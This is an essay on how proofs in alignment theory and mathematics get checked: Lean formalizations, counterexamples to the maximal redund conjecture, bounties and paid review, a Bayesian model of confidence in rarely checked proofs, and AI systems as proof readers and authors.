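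The first attempt at a repair failed too. The proof that Yamasaki and Kuroiwa (2024) announced in *Generalized quantum Stein's lemma* relied on a new inequality from two other papers. After other researchers found a problem with that inequality, Yamasaki and Kuroiwa added a note that their proof was no longer complete. Yamasaki then found another proof with Masahito Hayashi, which they published in August 2024 as *Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma and Second Law of Quantum Resource Theories*. Ludovico Lami independently proved the lemma that same month.

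In *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*, Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025) chose Hayashi and Yamasaki's proof over Lami's because the latter needs infinite-dimensional spaces, which Mathlib handles less well. By October 2025 their library had over 1,000 theorems and 15,000 lines of code. They found no fatal error in the proof, but two steps mishandled infinity. Relative entropy, the quantum counterpart of KL divergence, is infinite when one state rules out something that the other allows. One equation subtracted one relative entropy from another as if both were finite. Meiburg and colleagues rearranged the argument to use only sums.

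The other step repeatedly shrinks the gap between two quantities by a fixed proportion until it is as small as required. Hayashi and Yamasaki wrote that one could start from any sequence of states. But an infinite gap stays infinite however often one shrinks it, so the proof needs a starting sequence with a finite gap, which is easy to find.

Lean could catch these slips only because Meiburg and colleagues let relative entropy be infinite where Lean's usual convention would make it zero. This made much of the algebra harder, but they say they could not have caught the error otherwise.

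When they announced their own formalization, it still assumed a few standard facts without proof, including the data processing inequality, which says that processing two quantum states can't make them easier to tell apart. Kasaura, Tsukamoto and colleagues (2026) proved this inequality in *Lean-Quantum* and described it as the last missing component. Yamasaki, a co-author, had helped to prove the lemma and now also helped to formalize it.

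### What people learn by doing the work themselves

A person who formalizes a proof has to decide what every term means and justify every use of it. Meiburg and colleagues found an unnecessary assumption this way. Hayashi and Yamasaki had cited a property of their sets of states to show that some state minimizes the relative entropy, but the Lean proof didn't need it. Meiburg and colleagues learned about both the lemma and Lean by deciding how to treat infinity.

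People may also find a better argument. The usual proof of one step in the data processing inequality finds the best value with matrix calculus, which is laborious to formalize. Kasaura and colleagues wanted an argument better suited to Lean, so they replaced the calculus with a matrix version of Young's inequality, an elementary fact about products of numbers. They used AI to search for short proofs and useful lemmas, but only after people had broken the argument into small statements. By contrast, Lorell learned from his Lean proof that the conjecture about natural latents was true, but not why it had been hard to prove.

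Someone who formalizes a protocol by hand can still miss flaws in it. Irving had to choose a model of computation to write any code, and his choice seems to have removed two flaws in the paper's protocol without leading him to report either. Someone who asks a program for a proof can still learn much of what they would have learned by hand if they read its definitions and assumptions afterwards. The company Axiom Math took this approach with Aumann's agreement theorem, which says that two people who start from the same prior beliefs can't knowingly disagree. Its paper *Agree to Disagree* includes both the program's original output and a version that people cleaned up, so readers can compare the two.

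## Prizes for proofs and pay for reviewers

Harwood and Gillen were practising on the proof of the resampling theorem when they found its false step. Nobody had offered a prize for finding it. Prize money in this field has mostly gone to new work. In spring 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for the stochastic-to-deterministic conjecture, and two weeks later they announced a related bounty in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (2025). Wentworth had earlier run a contest to explain infra-Bayesianism, and ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, had offered $50,000 for progress on Kosoy's wider research agenda. The Alignment Research Center's ELK prize rewarded ideas for getting an AI system to report what it knows. The LessWrong page *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the results of the AI Alignment Prize.

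| Prize | Paid for | Judges | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic-to-deterministic bounty, 2025 | A proof | Wentworth and Lorell | $500 | They closed it with their own proof, which later failed |
| Maximal redund bounty, 2025 | A proof, or possibly a counterexample | Wentworth and Lorell | $500, plus $500 for also solving the first | A reader posted a counterexample, but the offer still stands |
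| Infra-Bayesianism contest, 2023 | An explanation | Wentworth | $1,480 | Matolcsi won 75% |
| ALTER prize, 2022–23 | A new theorem or definition | Kosoy, Appel, Adam Shimi and Daniel Filan | $50,000 | One entry, no award |
| ELK prize, 2022 | A proposal | Alignment Research Center | $274,000 | 32 winners from 197 entries |

None of these prizes was for checking an existing proof. The maximal redund bounty came closest, because Wentworth and Lorell said they might pay part of it for a counterexample.

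### The maximal redund conjecture

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable Γ a redund of two observations, X₁ and X₂, with error ε if I(Γ;X₁|X₂) and I(Γ;X₂|X₁) are both at most ε. These are the redundancy conditions for a stochastic natural latent. Γ need not mediate between X₁ and X₂.

A maximal redund Ω is a redund that contains nearly all the information about the observations that any other redund contains. In symbols, I(X₁,X₂;Γ|Ω) must be small for every redund Γ with error ε. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that any two variables have such an Ω, and that X₁ and X₂ together nearly determine it. They wanted all its errors to be at most a small multiple of ε, such as 2ε or 3ε.

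Suppose Alice and Bob each have a slip of paper with two random bits on it. Their first bits are always the same, and their second bits are unrelated. The first bit is a maximal redund, because neither slip reveals anything else about the other.

The conjecture is easy to prove when ε is zero, and the proof uses the same table of marked cells as the exact case of the natural latents conjecture. Ω is the label of the block that X₁ and X₂ fall into. Peter Gács and János Körner studied this variable in 1973. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes it as the highest-entropy variable that someone can compute from either observation alone. On the noisy line from the first section, the sent and received bits share information, but this variable is constant because the table has only one block. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*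 explains that mutual information measures how much two variables share, but not whether any variable carries the shared bits.

Wentworth and Lorell prove in their September paper that any natural latent is also a maximal redund. The conjecture would have guaranteed a maximal redund even for variables that have no natural latent. It would also have settled the stochastic-to-deterministic conjecture, which is the reason for the second $500. A stochastic natural latent is a redund, so Ω would contain nearly all its information about X₁ and X₂ and would mediate between them too.

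### Two counterexamples

Each redund may have only a small error, but Ω has to contain the information in all of them, and their errors can add up.

A commenter on the bounty post proposed a counterexample in which Alice tosses n coins and sends each result to Bob down a separate noisy line, which occasionally reverses it. Each toss is a redund, and its error is Bob's uncertainty about that toss. Ω has to nearly determine all n tosses, so its error should grow with n. The commenter saw a gap in this argument, since Ω might keep the shared part of each toss and drop the noise. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a proof that this was impossible. The commenter, tired of looking for places where the model might have cheated, posted the proof without verifying it.

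A short argument fills the gap. Because the lines are independent, each redundancy error of Ω is at least the sum of the corresponding errors on the separate lines. If the total stays bounded as n grows, Ω must have almost no error on at least one line. But a variable with no error on a noisy line must be independent of the bits on it, because the table for that line has only one block. A variable with almost no error therefore carries almost no information about those bits, so Ω can't nearly determine Alice's toss on that line.

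Grisha Pochuev later posted another counterexample under *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, with links to a preprint and code. In his example, Alice has a string of n random bits, and Bob receives a perfect copy, except that with probability ε the line loses the entire string. Each bit is a redund with error ε, because Bob lacks it only when the line fails.

Ω could be Alice's whole string or Bob's copy, which includes whether the string arrived. Alice's string has an error of nε, since it gives Bob n new bits whenever the line fails. Bob's copy has an error of roughly ε(log₂(1/ε) + 1.44), because Alice doesn't know whether the line failed. If the line fails one time in a trillion, the error for Bob's copy is about 41ε.

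Pochuev showed that every other choice of Ω also fails, whatever constant we allow. We can confirm this without the preprint. Let the constant be 3, the string seven bits long and ε one in a trillion.

1. Ω must leave at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about each bit of the string. Someone who guesses a bit from Ω is therefore wrong with a probability of at most 1.5ε.
2. For someone who knows the string, Ω may provide at most 3ε bits about whether the line failed. Failures have probability ε, so the distribution of Ω after a failure can differ from its overall distribution by at most 3 bits of KL divergence.
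3. With only 3 bits of divergence, an event as rare as a wrong guess can't become common. Even after a failure, a guess from Ω is wrong only about 10% of the time at most, so Ω reveals more than half a bit about each of the seven bits.
4. After a failure, Bob would thus learn more than 3.5 bits from Ω. This gives Ω a redundancy error of more than 3.5ε, although the limit is 3ε.

A larger constant only requires a longer string and a smaller ε. The conjecture is therefore false as Wentworth and Lorell stated it.

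Pochuev's comment describes the unavoidable error as of order nε, which is a little too strong. Bob's copy keeps the error at about 41ε for any string length, so this example does not rule out a bound such as a constant times ε log(1/ε). The older sketch, with the noisy lines, does rule it out, because n can grow there while ε stays fixed. It is therefore the stronger counterexample, although its author left it unfinished and thought a full proof "wouldn't be very exciting".

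The bounty post still offers $500, and neither Wentworth nor Lorell has replied to Pochuev there. They had said any payment for a counterexample would depend on how thoroughly it ruled out similar theorems. Some version of the conjecture may still be true. The commenter who proposed the noisy lines suggested letting the allowed error grow with the amount of shared information in Ω, which would make Alice's whole string acceptable in Pochuev's example. The stochastic-to-deterministic conjecture, which Lorell has since proved in Lean, avoids the problem because its deterministic latent has to match only one stochastic latent at a time.

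### Prizes for infra-Bayesianism

Wentworth announced his contest in March 2023, asking for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. He had already written three paragraphs with his best guess, and an entry had to add something to them to win. In *$500 Bounty/Contest* he warned that $500 was probably too little for the effort, and other people added $980.

No entry did exactly what Wentworth had asked. He gave 75% of the money, or $1,110, to Matolcsi for *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism*. In *Result Of The Bounty/Contest To Explain Infra-Bayes*, he called it the best conceptual explanation he had seen, although it used no mathematics. He was the intended reader, so he was a good judge of whether an explanation helped, but he could not have learned from this one whether Kosoy and Appel's proofs were correct.

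ALTER's prize was a hundred times Wentworth's original offer. Kosoy announced it in September 2022, more than a year before the deadline, and four of its eight topics involved infra-Bayesianism. A winning entry needed either a new theorem that was hard to prove or an unexpected new definition with natural properties. Reporting an error in an old proof would not have qualified, and harfe's refutation of one of Kosoy's conjectures would probably have been too easy to qualify.

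Kosoy was to choose three finalists, and ALTER named four judges, who would each give up to 4 points. An entry needed 12 of the possible 16 to win. Shimi and Filan could give only 8, so nobody could win without a combined 4 points or more from Kosoy and Appel, who had invented the theory. It would have been hard to find a panel without them, since hardly anyone else fully understood the theory. There was one submission, and the judges did not consider it good enough.

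The large sum did little to attract entrants, probably because they had to learn the theory and then prove something new in it. Kosoy promised no guidance, and her main reason for the prize was to find researchers who could work without much of it. The ELK prize had 197 entries, but it asked for proposals rather than proofs. An earlier AI Alignment Prize held four rounds between 2017 and 2019, and the number of entries fell from 40 to 37, 12 and finally 10. Its organizers blamed a lack of prestige and the time it took to run.

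### Proceedings and a planned journal

Reviewers get paid whether or not they find anything wrong. ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment, had about 120 attendees at its first meeting in 2024 and started its own proceedings. ILIAD (2025) reported that the first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months. The editors had randomly assigned two reviews to each person who submitted a paper, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Wentworth and Lorell wrote the earlier, stochastic version of the natural latents paper for ILIAD.

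For the 2025 ODYSSEY meeting, the editors offered about $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for a public summary. They promised the same pay for positive and negative reviews, and uninvited reviewers could earn the same fees. Someone who found an error in a submission could therefore be paid for reporting it, which none of the prizes clearly offered. With two or three reviews for each submission, the cost averaged about $850 per paper. First reports arrived promptly but later replies were slow, and the organizers had not yet sent the payments when they described the experiment.

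The public summaries, which the editors call reviewer abstracts, address what a theorem means more than whether its proof is valid. Daniel Herrmann wrote one for Abram Demski's paper on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making any observations. The paper draws on factored sets and Cartesian frames. Herrmann writes that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that mathematicians may find the proofs anticlimactic. He also explains that Demski treats two copies of an agent, each seeing something different, the same as one agent that might see either thing. That point alone could take a reader days to work out, but Herrmann does not say in the abstract which proofs he checked.

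*An alignment journal*, by Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, announced a permanent journal, initially for theoretical work. They expected to open submissions in April 2026 at the earliest and had funding for the first year. Geoffrey Irving, who formalized the debate theorem, and Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, are on the advisory board. Under their plans, anyone could volunteer to review, and reviewers would receive an AI-written report on the paper only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't influence them.

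The Alignment journal proposes paying roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. One possible formula starts with $100 plus $20 a page and doubles that total for an excellent review. Delivering the review before the four-week deadline adds $100 for each week early, and writing the reviewer abstract adds $300. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. MacKinlay and Riedel consider about $3,000 per paper reasonable, since a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

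The page count excludes appendices, where authors often put their longest proofs. A reviewer of a paper with 20 pages of text and 100 pages of proofs in the appendix would start from the same $500 as a reviewer of a 20-page paper with no appendix. The editors say they may adjust the amount for long appendices. For theoretical papers, they should probably pay for every page of proof they want someone to read.

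Confidentiality may also limit what outsiders learn. Reviewers and authors would discuss the paper in private, and an author who could not agree with the reviewers on the abstract could withdraw the paper. If a reviewer found a fatal error in a paper that was already on a forum, readers there might never hear of it, although the draft policy does let reviewers publish their own comments. Harwood and Gillen instead posted their objection under the theorem, where later readers could see it.

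Small fees can attract reviewers. Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* describes a journal that pays $100 per review. The journal has published 50 papers, and more than 500 reviewers have registered. Finding people who know these frameworks will be harder. ILIAD (2026) planned for only 150 to 200 people at its third meeting, and its programme covered many branches of theory.

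Fellowships pay for a researcher's time rather than for a report. Matolcsi spent his three months on infra-Bayesianism during a fellowship, and Harwood and Gillen worked through the resampling proof in a project with Dovetail. Dovetail's call for its 2025 fellowship, published that August, links to the maximal redund bounty. A fellow can spend weeks learning a framework before checking anything in it, which a reviewer wouldn't do for $600. But fellows usually choose their own topics, so a fellowship doesn't guarantee that anyone will read a particular proof.

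### Would a bounty for errors work?

An author could offer money to anyone, including strangers, who finds a mistake in a published theorem, and would pay only if somebody succeeds. One reader who considered trying the maximal redund problem said it needed little background, was precise, and had probably had fewer than ten people working on it. The same is true of many forum theorems. Counterexamples are also far easier to check than to find.

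Bounties for finding errors pay poorly. Suppose a proof takes 20 hours to check, as the resampling proof did, and has a one in ten chance of containing a serious error. A $500 bounty is then worth $50 on average, or $2.50 an hour. Someone who confirms that the proof is sound gets nothing, although that may be what other researchers need to know. If nobody claims the bounty, outsiders can't tell whether several people checked the proof or nobody did. A fee for a written report, with a bonus for any error, would avoid both problems but cost more.

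The authors would often have to decide whether to pay. This matters mainly when a reader says that a step is missing and the author thinks the step is obvious. With a counterexample, such as Kumar's table of four cells, everyone can see that the claim is false. Paying an outside judge would help, but infra-Bayesianism has hardly any.

Language models make these judgements more work, since anyone can now send in dozens of plausible objections with little effort. A commenter on the journal's announcement suggested that authors put down a deposit, which reviewers would keep if they rejected the paper as machine-made rubbish. The person who replied for the journal liked the idea but expected problems with universities' finance rules.

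For a theorem with a short statement, an author can avoid most of this by accepting only disproofs in Lean. The author writes the negation of the theorem in a trusted file, and comparator checks whether a submission proves it. Such a bounty would have worked for the resampling theorem, which was false, but it would not reveal a faulty proof of a true theorem.

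## How much confidence a rarely checked theorem deserves

An unclaimed bounty for errors in a proof could mean that the proof is sound or that nobody has checked it. The same is true of a forum post with no comments. A short calculation shows roughly how much the difference matters.

### What a reader's silence is worth

Suppose a proof is sound with probability p before anyone but its author reads it. If it has a fatal flaw, each reader has a chance d of catching it, independently of the others. After k readers have found nothing, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the proof is sound as

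p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)ᵏ).

Suppose the probability p that a proof is correct, before anyone checks it, is 0.7. If three careful readers, who would each catch a fatal flaw half the time (d = 0.5), find none, the probability rises to 0.95. If three skimmers, who would each catch one 5% of the time (d = 0.05), find none, it rises only to 0.73. It would take 41 skimmers to give as much assurance as the three careful readers. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or d for proofs on alignment forums.

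The catch rate d depends on more than skill. A reader has to open the proof, reach the bad step, notice it, trust their own judgement over the author's, and tell somebody. Suppose ten people could follow a proof, but each has only a one in ten chance of having read it carefully. Each then catches a flaw 5% of the time on average. If none of the ten reports a flaw, the probability that the proof is correct rises only from 0.7 to 0.80.

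An author's reliability can matter as much as readers' checks. If 95% of an author's proofs are sound, a new proof that nobody has read deserves as much confidence as the proof in the example did after three careful readings. But outsiders can estimate this reliability only if somebody has checked the author's earlier proofs.

### Shared assumptions and long chains

Readers are rarely independent. Suppose every reader would miss half of all fatal flaws because they share the same assumptions, while any careful reader would catch the other half. Each reader still catches half of all flaws, but later readers catch nothing that the first would miss. The probability that the proof is sound then rises from 0.7 to 0.82 after one reader finds no fatal flaw, and it is still 0.82 after a hundred readers find none.

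Real groups fall somewhere in between. People who learned a framework from its inventor probably share more blind spots than strangers do, and two runs of the same language model may share nearly all of them. Even people who work separately can make the same mistake. Gillen, like Wentworth and Lorell before him, attributed the numbers that refuted the resampling theorem to rounding error. A reader and a numerical test are less likely to fail together than two readers, because the test doesn't rely on the proof's argument.

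People who accept a theorem on somebody else's word add nothing to k. If a hundred people accept a theorem because two experts vouch for it, only two people have checked it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result. Most mathematicians therefore believe most theorems on testimony.

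Small doubts also add up within a theory. If a result depends on ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. To be 95% sure of all ten, we would need to be about 99.5% sure of each. But mistakes tend to cluster in the work of careless or tired authors, so if one step is right, the others are more likely to be right too. This usually raises the chance that all ten are right, which could be as high as 95% if mistakes cluster strongly enough.

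### How often published proofs are wrong

Ideally, p would come from data on how often proofs fail. Two large AI scans of the mathematical literature give rough figures, but neither figure is a measured error rate.

Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, had an automated system work out its own proofs of the theorems in tens of thousands of papers and compare them with the published ones. It reported errors in these shares of papers:

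| Field | Papers | Share with a reported error |
|---|---|---|
| History and overview | 403 | 13.6% |
| Dynamical systems | 20,666 | 11.4% |
| Numerical analysis | 23,761 | 9.6% |
| Category theory | 3,720 | 6.1% |
| Geometric topology | 446 | 3.6% |

Rivin does not report how many of these errors a specialist confirmed, and elsewhere in the paper gives the rate for category theory as 0%. The system found fault with seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, but for four of them it also judged its own proof to be wrong. For one of the four, it offered a counterexample with the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, and described the gaps between them as unbounded, although no gap is larger than 2. The table therefore records how often a 2025 system objected to a paper, and some of those objections were mistaken.

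The other scan is Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI systems translated into Lean. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* reports that the collection held 27,939 papers on 5 December 2026. According to a Chinese technology report, 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), 1,109 of them, about 4%, have an entry for refuted key results. Such an entry means that the AI translated a claim into Lean, failed to prove it, and found a counterexample that Lean accepted.

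The counterexample refutes the translation, which may not match what the author meant. 新智元 compares this to a pupil who copies down the wrong problem and then solves it perfectly. Google DeepMind warns users not to treat a discrepancy as proof of an error, and its records show that nobody had yet contacted the papers' authors. The 4% also leaves out every faulty proof of a true statement, because a true statement has no counterexample. The real share of flawed papers could therefore be higher or lower than 4%.

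Many of the flaws may be easy to repair. In a paper on Bayesian learning, several theorems assumed that a loss function reaches its minimum. The AI's counterexample was a curve that falls towards zero forever without reaching it, as 1/x does. The AI then added the missing condition and proved the corrected theorems.

Most forum proofs have had less scrutiny than the papers in either scan, so a p of 0.7 for them isn't absurd, though it may be too pessimistic.

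Finding an error doesn't guarantee a correction. In *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing* (2012), a mathematician describes finding an error in a monograph and sending its managing editor an eight-page note in June 2007 that largely repaired it. One author replied with a very brief comment. The mathematician later submitted a longer manuscript that discussed the error. A year and nine months after the first note, the editor declined to handle the correction or have an independent person examine it. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) describes an error in a refereed journal that led at least one later author into further errors. Forums do better here because a reader can post an objection directly under the theorem.

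### Voevodsky's undetected mistakes

Vladimir Voevodsky won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2002. In a March 2014 talk at the Institute for Advanced Study, he described two of his own mistakes that had survived for years.

The first was in a paper from the early 1990s that was central to Voevodsky's later work. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it from 1993 onwards. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on the material while a colleague, Pierre Deligne, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He proved a weaker and more complicated lemma, which was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

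The other mistake lasted longer. Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem in higher category theory around 1990. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the theorem was false, but he did not identify the false step in their proof. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until the autumn of 2013.

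He concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. In the model, a good reputation raises p but lowers d. If p is 0.9 but three trusting readers only skim the proof, the probability that it is sound rises to 0.91. If the author is less reliable and p is 0.7, but three readers check the proof carefully, the probability rises to 0.95.

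SciLogs' *Voevodsky and Proof Assistants* describes how this experience made Voevodsky worry that undetected flaws could corrupt mathematics. He began using a proof assistant for his own work. In the post *The mathematician and Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky on using automated proof assistants*, which has extracts from his 2014 talk, he says he no longer has to worry all the time about mistakes or about how to convince others. The Institute for Advanced Study's summary of the talk, *Univalent Foundations*, gives his estimate that a mathematician's work is 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification, and his view that more original insights require more verification later. If he was right, the work of people who invent new frameworks needs more checking than most mathematicians' work, and fewer people are available to check it.

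### What proofs are for

In the model, a proof is a way to find out whether a statement is true. Philosophers and mathematicians disagree about how well this describes what proofs do.

The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that a proof on paper convinces nobody by itself. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem as they explain it to one another, simplify the proof, generalize it and use it in other work. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expected formal proofs that computer programs are correct to be so long and dull that nobody would want to discuss them, and concluded that such proofs could not earn the same trust.

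"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" was right that hardly anyone wants to read long formal proofs, but a proof assistant's kernel can check millions of lines automatically. The paper's argument still applies to definitions, which people have to read and discuss before they can know what a formal theorem means. By its standard, most of the infra-Bayesian proofs of 2020 have barely entered the social process the paper describes.

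The philosopher Silvia De Toffoli uses the term "simil-proof" for an argument that looks like a proof to competent people who have checked it, whether or not it is one. She holds that a simil-proof can justify believing a theorem even if somebody later finds a fatal flaw. Otherwise, mathematicians would almost never know whether their beliefs were justified. On this view, Wentworth and Lorell could have been justified in believing the resampling theorem when they published it, though their own numerical searches counted against it. Readers who congratulated them without checking the proof had only their testimony to rely on.

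*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) goes further, arguing that a proof can be formally correct without being valuable, and that a failed proof can be valuable. Mathematicians mainly want to understand the structures they study, and a correct proof contributes little to that if its statement is dull or nobody can follow it. The paper quotes the mathematician William Thurston on the four-colour theorem, which two mathematicians proved in 1976 with a huge computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy over the proof reflected a desire for one people could understand, and had little to do with doubts about the result. Readers of Lorell's Lean proof have a similar complaint, since few of them doubt the conjecture but none can yet explain why it is true.

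Their main example of a valuable mistake comes from Henri Poincaré, who founded the field of algebraic topology in a paper full of errors. He claimed that a three-dimensional space must be a sphere if it passes a certain algebraic test. He later found a space that passes the test but isn't a sphere, and replaced the claim with what became the Poincaré conjecture. Work on that conjecture led to three Fields Medals and a fourth that its winner declined. An error has to be found before anyone can learn from it, and this one was fruitful because Poincaré noticed it and many others took up the question.

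Weatherall and Wolfson locate the justification for a theorem in the whole process of looking for counterexamples, trying known techniques and connecting the result with others. They do not claim that a wrong proof justifies its conclusion. They know of no case in which an error in a central, widely credited theorem took more than a century of active research to detect. They set aside cases in which people lose interest in a field before anyone finds its errors, but this is the most likely way for an error in a niche framework to survive. Discussion of natural abstractions, for instance, had dwindled by the time one of the 2023 reviewers looked back on their review.

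A flawed proof about idealized agents may still give a researcher useful ideas. But an engineer who cites a theorem as a reason to trust a real system needs the theorem to be true and its assumptions to hold for that system.

### The harm in a false proof of a true theorem

Mathematicians often treat a faulty proof as a minor embarrassment if the theorem is true. Zeilberger (2026) reported in December that Google DeepMind's project had found a false step in the proof of a lemma in one of his papers. The lemma was correct, and the project supplied an easy fix. He thinks the referees missed the error because they believed the lemma and read the passage a little too quickly. Jeremy Avigad, a logician whom Weatherall and Wolfson discuss, has argued that ordinary mathematical methods work partly because they are robust against small errors.

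This defence relies on knowing that the theorem is true, and people usually learn that from a correct proof. Until they know they have one, the chance that the theorem is true is s + (1 − s)t, where s is the chance that the existing proof is sound and t is the chance that the theorem is true if the proof is unsound. Let s be 0.73, the figure for the three skimmers. If t is 0.9, the theorem has a 97% chance of being true, and whether the proof is sound hardly matters. If t is 0.3, the chance is 81%.

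In an established field, t may well be high, because specialists know many special cases and related results that would conflict with a false theorem. There is less reason to expect a high t in alignment frameworks. The resampling theorem was false, and so was the claim about control in Cartesian frames that Garrabrant had called trivial. After the proof of his claim about exponential families failed, Wentworth thought the claim was 80% likely to be false. These cases probably make t look lower than it is, since a counterexample is easier to recognize than a gap in the proof of a true theorem.

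The stochastic-to-deterministic conjecture partly supports the defence. The Lean proof later confirmed that some constant works, but nobody has proved a constant nearly as small as the 9 claimed in the failed proof. Someone who relied on the failed proof is therefore unaffected only if they didn't need the constant to be that small.

A faulty proof can also do harm before anyone finds the flaw. People may reuse its method, as they did with the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, and carry the mistake into other results. They may also stop looking for a correct proof. Harwood and Gillen dropped their plan to try for the natural latents bounty when Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof.

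Zeilberger's mistake was harmless by comparison. The lemma was true, the repair was easy, and nobody seems to have relied on the bad step. But he could be sure the mistake was harmless only after it had been found, in this case not by a person.

### AI systems as readers of proofs

Language models can now read far more proofs than people can, and some of the errors they find are real. Zeilberger's error is a clear case, because he confirmed it himself. *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, in The Decoder, describes how Aletheia, an earlier Google DeepMind system, caught an error that cryptography experts had missed. Scientific American reports that Gauss, a system from the company Math, Inc., turned a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean, and that the company's systems can detect and correct minor errors in papers.

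Authors can use a report of an error without trusting the system that wrote it, because they can check the error themselves. Zeilberger found both the mistake and the correct reasoning obvious once he looked at the passage. If a model reports no error, that is only as reassuring as the model is good at catching real errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 proofs have fatal flaws, and a model catches 40 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound proofs.

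- The model objects to about 88 proofs, fewer than half of which are flawed. Checking 88 objections is still much less work than reading 1,000 proofs.
- Of the roughly 912 proofs that the model passes, 10 are flawed. A proof that it passes is sound with a probability of about 99%, up from 95% beforehand.

The 99% depends on the catch rate of 80%, which somebody would have to measure in the relevant field. A model may do well on standard algebra and badly on infra-Bayesianism, which makes up very little of its training data. Researchers could test this with little effort by planting errors in proofs they already trust and counting how many the model finds. The original resampling proof would also make a good test if the model had not seen the correction.

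A model that produces a Lean proof gives stronger evidence than one that merely approves a written proof. An extreme example is the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes an announcement on the Lean community's blog that it had "full confidence" in the proof. Mathematicians have known the statement for over 150 years, so there is little doubt about what the theorem means, whereas few people could be as sure of what a theorem about infradistributions means.

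Google DeepMind's project has a related weakness. If a paper relies on a known result that nobody has formalized, the AI may add that result as an axiom. The project calls such results megatheorems. According to Radar Digital, the records list these dependencies, so users can inspect them. But if the AI has misstated a megatheorem, Lean may accept a false conclusion.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who are among the people who know Lean best, worry about haste. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, they support a large, coordinated effort but expect a badly run one to do lasting damage. AI may also help compare statements. 新智元 reports that Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich has built HumanLean, a system that helps researchers trace the assumptions behind a formal proof and find differences between the code and the prose.

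### AI systems as authors

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. At a week per manuscript, one specialist would need about 14 years to read them all carefully.

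OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, while others clarified assumptions or updated a reference.

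Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4%, but this counts only errors found within a day. All three trace back to a single sign error, so they are not independent and provide little evidence about the value of Lean. Xena notes that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code and that none of the three withdrawn ones did. But if the original error had struck a manuscript at random, it would have had about a 55% chance of landing in one without code. The better reason to trust the formalized results is that Lean's kernel would reject a proof with a sign error.

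A conference or journal could require a video in which an author explains the work, to try to ensure that somebody understands it. Reviewers would then have a person who can answer questions and whose reputation depends on the answers. The rule would also make it harder to submit a proof that no human has read.

Lorell had not gone through his Lean proof closely, so he could have explained the theorem in a video but not much of the argument. His theorem is still far more secure than the one from 2025. The people who wrote the 2025 proof could have explained every step on camera, but one of those steps was false.
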